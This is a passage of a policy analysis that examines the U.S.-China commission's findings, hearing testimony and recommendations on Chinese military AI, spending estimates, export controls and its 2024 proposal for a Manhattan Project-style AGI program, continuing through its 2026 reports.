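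These purchase records are the best support for the finding, because they show actual deals between commercial companies and the PLA. They also provided part of the answer to Helberg's question. One supplier, the Chinese AI company 4Paradigm, had a contract for battlefield decision software, and its early investors included Sequoia's Chinese affiliate. But the contracts don't show how well the PLA's purchases worked.

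### The spending figures

The commission clearly mistook a forecast of China's investment in AI for a forecast of government spending. It wrote that China's "total government spending on AI development" would grow by 27 percent a year, up to $27 billion by 2026. Note 258 cites an October 2022 article by the journalist Ben Wodecki about a forecast from the market research firm IDC. In a version of the article on another site, *China set to more than double AI spending by 2026*, Wodecki (2022) gave the figure as China's investment in AI and did not attribute the spending to the government.

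IDC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Market Will Exceed US$26.7 Billion by 2026* (2022) covers all buyers, including banks, telecom companies and manufacturers. It forecasts $2.51 billion in local government spending and $1.37 billion in central government spending in 2026. Together they come to $3.88 billion, about 15 percent of the total, so the commission's figure was almost seven times too high.

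The growth rate looks wrong too. Wodecki's article gave a rate of around 27 percent a year from 2021 to 2026, probably taken from IDC's 26.5 percent rate for AI spending worldwide. At 27 percent a year, China's spending would more than triple in five years, but the article described it as more than doubling.

The Chinese state may still spend much more on AI than $3.88 billion a year. IDC counted government purchases of technology, which may not include subsidies or state investment funds. Allen put total government spending on China's 2017 AI plan in the tens of billions of dollars and noted that two regional governments had each committed about $14.7 billion. But those figures are commitments with no annual breakdown, and Kania had explained why announced sums are unreliable, so they don't support the commission's number.

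The commission had better estimates of PLA spending. A 2021 CSET study used public contracts to estimate that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. An earlier CSET study had put the figure for 2018 at no more than $2.7 billion. Because military AI had advanced, the commission thought it "reasonable to consider" that spending had since passed $2.7 billion.

This is plausible but unproven, because technical progress does not measure spending and the commission gave no later spending data. If the PLA spent $1.6 billion in 2021, its spending would have had to grow about 30 percent a year to reach $2.7 billion in 2023. IDC expected slower growth in government AI spending, about 24 percent a year for local governments and 19 percent for the central government. But the $1.6 billion was a minimum that left out classified contracts, so the PLA may have started much closer to $2.7 billion.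 The two studies may also have counted different things, since the earlier one covered research and development and the later one included purchases. The safest conclusion is that the PLA was spending billions of dollars a year on AI, or close to it, and that nobody outside China had a good estimate of the trend.

### The four recommendations

The section ends its findings with four requests to Congress:

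- Hold hearings on a single export licensing system, to combine the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods with the State Department's list of arms.
- Let CFIUS review foreign investments in American companies that could help another country become technologically self-sufficient or harm American competitiveness.
- Create a framework for judging the security risks of electronic products from China, and consider tariffs among the remedies.
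- Ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to evaluate the chip controls within 180 days and update its report every year.

The proposed audit is the most closely connected to the AI testimony. It would cover the main points the witnesses disputed: whether China was evading the controls, whether allies were cooperating, and whether Chinese companies were developing their own chips. Asking for better information was sensible because the evidence was so mixed.

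The CFIUS proposal fits the testimony less well. Kilcrease had said the committee was already short of capacity, but the commission proposed giving it more cases without recommending more staff. None of the four recommendations included Allen's request for $44.6 million for BIS, the most specific proposal in the AI testimony, even though the commission agreed that BIS lacked the capacity to enforce its rules.

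None of the four proposed an American program to build AI, though the commission would call for an AGI program a year later. Kania had urged Congress to sustain funding for science, keep skilled people in the country and help the Pentagon buy commercial technology faster, but the commission's requests in this section were about restricting or examining trade and investment.

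## The February 2024 hearing and the AGI recommendation

Bartholomew had left the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission before its technology hearing on February 1, 2024. Robin Cleveland was the commission's acting chairman, and Jacob Helberg and Michael Wessel co-chaired the hearing. A Republican and a Democrat always co-chair the commission's hearings, as Michael Kuiken, a commissioner by that autumn, explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*.

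Three of the nine witnesses provided most of the testimony on AI. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security covered the PLA's weapons and command systems, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND covered online propaganda, and Ngor Luong of CSET covered money and regulation. Stokes and Beauchamp-Mustafaga had both worked on the commission's staff, and Luong later joined it. The three were often more cautious than the commissioners questioning them, even though these ties could have made them eager to agree.

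### Helberg's argument about parity

Helberg argued in his opening statement that technological parity with China would not be enough for the United States. China has about four times as many people, he reasoned, so if it matched American technology and productivity, its economy could be four times as large, and perhaps its military too. "So parity means the West is losing," he told the hearing. He wanted American policy to aim for "technology dominance."

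The arithmetic is right, but it depends on average productivity across the whole economy, not on having the best technology. Jeffrey Ding had told the commission a year earlier that China was poor at spreading new technology. If he was right, Chinese laboratories could catch up with American ones while most Chinese workers still produced far less than Americans. Helberg's argument is therefore a better reason to worry about China's long-term growth than to race to build any particular AI system.

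### What the PLA wanted and what it had

Stokes described how AI fits into the PLA's plans for a war with the United States. American forces depend on networks, and the PLA hopes to attack the weak points that hold those forces together, such as satellite links and supply systems, instead of fighting ship against ship. Finding those points during a battle would require processing information faster than people can. In 2020 China set a goal of speeding up intelligentization by 2027, alongside two older programs to mechanize its forces and connect them to networks.

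He found much less evidence of AI in service. He told the commissioners that public information about the PLA fielding such systems at scale "remains fairly sparse" and that Chinese military drones still relied heavily on human operators. Commercial companies could fly world-class drone swarms, and the PLA might adopt that skill quickly. Stokes expected the PLA to use AI early for maintenance and logistics, where it could adapt commercial software, and only later for command decisions. Less than three months earlier, the commission had reported "rapid progress" in Chinese defense AI. His testimony supports that description for research and testing, but not for what Chinese troops were using.

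Stokes also listed reasons why the PLA might fall short. It had copied or stolen many earlier weapons, but intelligentization would require it to invent new ones. The Strategic Support Force, a branch of the PLA that appeared to control most of its AI resources, might not want to share them. Corruption, a shortage of skilled staff and the rising cost of maintaining older ships and aircraft could also slow the work.

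Cleveland asked whether AI would move decisions from Beijing to commanders in the field. Stokes thought it could shift them in either direction. A mid-level officer with a political commissar at his side might avoid a system that fails unpredictably. But leaders who distrust their officers might try to make every decision themselves and have machines pass the orders down. Beauchamp-Mustafaga worried about the second possibility, because Xi Jinping had publicly disparaged his commanders and might accept "a magical AI system" as a replacement. Both witnesses said it was too early to tell.

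### How AI could start or widen a war

Stokes thought drones could cause escalation in three ways. Leaders might send them on missions too dangerous for a crew, the other side might see a drone's movements as more provocative than its owner intended, or a drone might malfunction. AI could also help each side disable the other's command networks. In a crisis, both would then have a reason to attack before they lost the ability to.

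Stokes's most serious example concerned nuclear weapons. Countries hide missiles on trucks and submarines so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a first strike. AI that combined data from many sensors might find them, which would weaken deterrence. Stokes called this theoretical but possibly feasible in the medium term. Chinese experts feared that the United States would develop the capability first, and he suggested that this fear could be one reason China was expanding its nuclear arsenal.

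Commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked whether Chinese writers discussed the dangers of autonomous weapons. Stokes answered that Chinese experts saw the risk of an accidental crisis, and that Beijing preferred to start crises "at a time and place of their choosing." He recommended talks with China on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons and on how each country tests its systems. He did not expect much from the talks soon, and thought a verified arms control agreement might be decades away.

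Stokes was less convincing on export controls. He wanted "bold action" to hold back China's military AI, but narrow enough not to hurt American companies. When Commissioner Randall Schriver asked for details, Stokes praised the chip controls of October 2022 but agreed that they were "leaky," since Chinese buyers could still use smugglers or rent computing power through the cloud. Friedberg then asked how anyone could restrict only the military uses of a technology as general as electricity. Stokes conceded that this was "very hard, if not impossible." His proposal then amounted to controlling whatever the United States could without damaging its own industry, which is sensible but no longer specifically about military AI.

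### Propaganda and the limits of chip controls

Beauchamp-Mustafaga had read what PLA researchers wrote about generative AI, which produces text and images. The researchers seemed to have paid little attention to ChatGPT until March 2023, four months after its release. They then discussed using such systems to run large networks of fake social media accounts, build public chatbots with a hidden bias, and undermine support for foreign leaders. One PLA-affiliated researcher, Li Bicheng, had been working on a system for online propaganda since at least 2016.

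He had no direct evidence that the PLA was using generative AI in this way. He argued only that it could, because it had access to free models and even the original ChatGPT would be "more than adequate" for its basic needs. If an old model is good enough, neither American controls on the most advanced chips nor a better American model will do much to prevent Chinese propaganda.

He also stressed how much PLA researchers feared American propaganda. They followed public reports of U.S. government activity closely and took them as proof of hostile intent, and some called for China to respond in kind. He thought Washington should explore an agreement with Beijing to ban governments from using AI for social media manipulation, since China had already endorsed the principle in a 2023 paper.

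Helberg asked the panel whether ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, might be using TikTok data to train a large language model. Beauchamp-Mustafaga replied that he had no specific information. Stokes reasoned that any large technology company would probably use such data if it could. Helberg then asked, "just for the record," whether they believed there was a risk. Stokes said yes, which turned his guess into a statement for the record. His answer is evidence that the risk was plausible, but not that ByteDance was using the data this way.

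### Luong on money and regulation

Luong gave the commission more detail on the state-backed guidance funds that Elsa Kania had described in 2019. The state typically puts in the first 20 to 30 percent of a fund's capital to attract private investors who would otherwise avoid the risk, but many of the other investors are state-owned companies and banks. The funds often raise less than they plan and leave much of the money unspent, and some regions set up AI funds even though they had few AI companies. Fundraising fell 35 percent in 2022.

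The state had other ways to influence the industry. It had research laboratories inside companies, and companies managed nearly 40 percent of the 469 known state key laboratories. It also owned shares in AI companies. For example, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group held 36 percent of the surveillance company Hikvision.

Luong considered China a leader in AI research by its number of papers and citations. In 2019, Ding had reported that Chinese AI papers received fewer citations than the world average. A country that publishes more papers tends to collect more citations in total, so Luong's testimony does not show that the average Chinese paper had improved. She also cited an estimate that China had only a tenth of the AI workers it needed.

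Beijing had issued three main sets of AI rules since 2021, on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. A draft standard would have required companies to reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of it was "illegal and unhealthy information," a category that includes political material. Clear rules can help companies by establishing what they may sell, but participants at a Chinese forum on AI law complained that developers would need to hire staff for risk assessment as well as engineering. Luong thought it was too early to know whether the rules would slow innovation.

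She expected American chip controls to hurt Chinese AI in the short term, because companies that trained large language models used Nvidia's chips more often than Chinese chips. Like Kania in 2023, she warned that the controls also gave Beijing more reason to seek self-sufficiency. She wanted the Treasury Department to extend its planned limits on American investment beyond software designed "exclusively" for military or surveillance use, because most AI also has civilian uses.

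### The November 2024 recommendation

The commission submitted its *2024 Report to Congress* on November 19. All twelve commissioners approved it, including five who were not on the commission in February. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

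The commission suggested two specific measures. The first was to give the executive branch authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Long contracts would help a company justify building a data center that takes years to pay for itself. The second was to have the secretary of defense give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority for government orders. A supplier of chips or electrical equipment would have to fill a DX order before those of its ordinary customers and before most other military orders.

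Neither measure had a budget or deadline, and the recommendation did not explain how the government would test or control an AGI. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* also noted the lack of specific funding plans. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose, since the commission emphasized contracts with private companies, while the army controlled the wartime project.

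A more basic problem is that the definition of AGI combines two different goals. The commission wanted systems at least as good as humans, but added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." A system could match an ordinary person at everything without beating the best physicist at physics. The people running a program need to know which goal they are pursuing, because the second is much harder and more dangerous. The wording was also unsettled, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted the report as saying that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest minds.

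### Comparing the recommendation with the testimony

The February testimony on AI offers little direct support for an AGI program. The terms "AGI," "general intelligence" and "Manhattan" do not appear in Helberg's opening statement, in Stokes's testimony, in the spoken statements of Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Luong, or in the discussion of military AI. Helberg came closest when he called AI "a factory for intelligence" that could "solve any puzzle." Stokes urged the United States to stay at the cutting edge of military AI, but by this he meant testing systems thoroughly and reforming how the Pentagon buys technology.

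Helberg's view of parity is a more likely source for the idea. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report's chapter on AI and other new fields, argued that whichever country led in key technologies would "tip the balance of power in its favor," especially where the first to succeed gains a lasting advantage. If AGI is such a technology, coming second could be a disaster, and a race follows naturally. But the witnesses who discussed AI in February did not examine whether AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage.

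The commission also wrote that the two countries were "neck and neck," a line quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. (The headline is misleading because the proposal came from an advisory commission, not Congress.) In the full sentence, the commission wrote that the leader varies by technology, so the line is not a claim about AI in particular. Beauchamp-Mustafaga had testified that Chinese developers of language models were improving but that American models still led.

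The testimony fits the commission's fourth recommendation, on export controls, much better. The commission asked Congress to give BIS more experts, agents and modern data systems, much as Gregory Allen had urged in 2023. It also proposed a task force to assess the existing controls and design new ones that would minimize harm to American and allied economies, which was close to what Stokes had wanted.

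At the hearing, Beauchamp-Mustafaga had explained that PLA researchers treat American public documents as evidence of American intentions. They would probably read a call for a new Manhattan Project the same way, and some would use it to argue for a Chinese one. China might pursue AGI anyway, but the commission should have weighed this risk before recommending an openly declared race.

### Was China racing?

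Helberg defended the proposal by pointing to China's rapid progress toward AGI and warning that it could shift the global balance of power, according to Digital Watch. Critics doubt that China was racing toward AGI. Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan 2026). He described a Chinese effort to build up every part of the AI industry, from chips to applications, and to put AI to use.

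Luong's testimony fits Chan's account. The policies she described aimed at self-sufficiency, military modernization, economic growth and political control. The largest Chinese programs she listed supported research and technology companies in general, and in December 2023 the national science foundation announced only six basic research projects on generative AI. This doesn't rule out a secret program, and Chinese companies may have aims that differ from the government's. The commissioners also received classified briefings in 2024, so they may have seen evidence that the public has not. But the public evidence supports Chan's description more than Helberg's.

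The case for the proposal does not depend entirely on China racing to build AGI. If the first country to build it would gain a huge and lasting advantage, the United States might want to be first whatever China was doing. But without a close rival, the United States would have more time for testing and security, and a crash program would be harder to justify.

### From AGI to data and the AI supply chain

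In February 2025, Schriver, by then vice chair, and Kuiken discussed the proposal with Axios (2025), which described a political climate that was favorable in some ways. Both parties were eager to outcompete China, and neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned to regulate AI companies much. But a Manhattan Project would require far more public money than light regulation, so support for light regulation did not guarantee support for the project.

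Quantum technology was more prominent in the commission's 2025 report. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that the commission wanted a sweeping program to keep the United States ahead and mentioned AI alongside quantum technology as a source of economic and military power.

In March 2026 the commission published *Two Loops*, a paper by Luong, who had become a senior policy analyst on its staff. Luong found that most Chinese AI laboratories published their models for anyone to use and charged much less than foreign competitors for their high-end products. More users led to more improvements, which attracted more users. Developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That number measures popularity, not quality, but the United States could lose the competition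 for users even if it had the most capable system.

The commission turned to data in August 2026. The Chinese news site Guancha summarized a Reuters story on the commission's report in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). The commission argued that American companies had nearly used up the open internet as training material, while China was collecting data from factories, businesses and the physical world that no one could download. Helen Toner and Allen had objected in earlier hearings that data seldom transfer from one task to another. Their objection largely doesn't apply to this argument, because records from industrial robots are well suited to training industrial robots.

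Kuiken, now vice chair, called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation. He had led a delegation to China the previous month, the commission's first visit in seven years, and complained that the Chinese side had not arranged many of the meetings he sought. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in American policy rather than a neutral investigator. Chinese officials therefore see little benefit in letting technology executives speak to it, so the commission relies more on documents and American experts.

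The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) appeared on November 18, with Schriver as chair. It contains 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identified AI, chips and data security as the report's main subjects. One chapter covers how China collects data and turns it into "assets and ammunition." Another, the first part of a longer study, covers China's attempt to control all of AI production "from wafer to weights," meaning from the silicon in chips to the numbers that make up a trained model.
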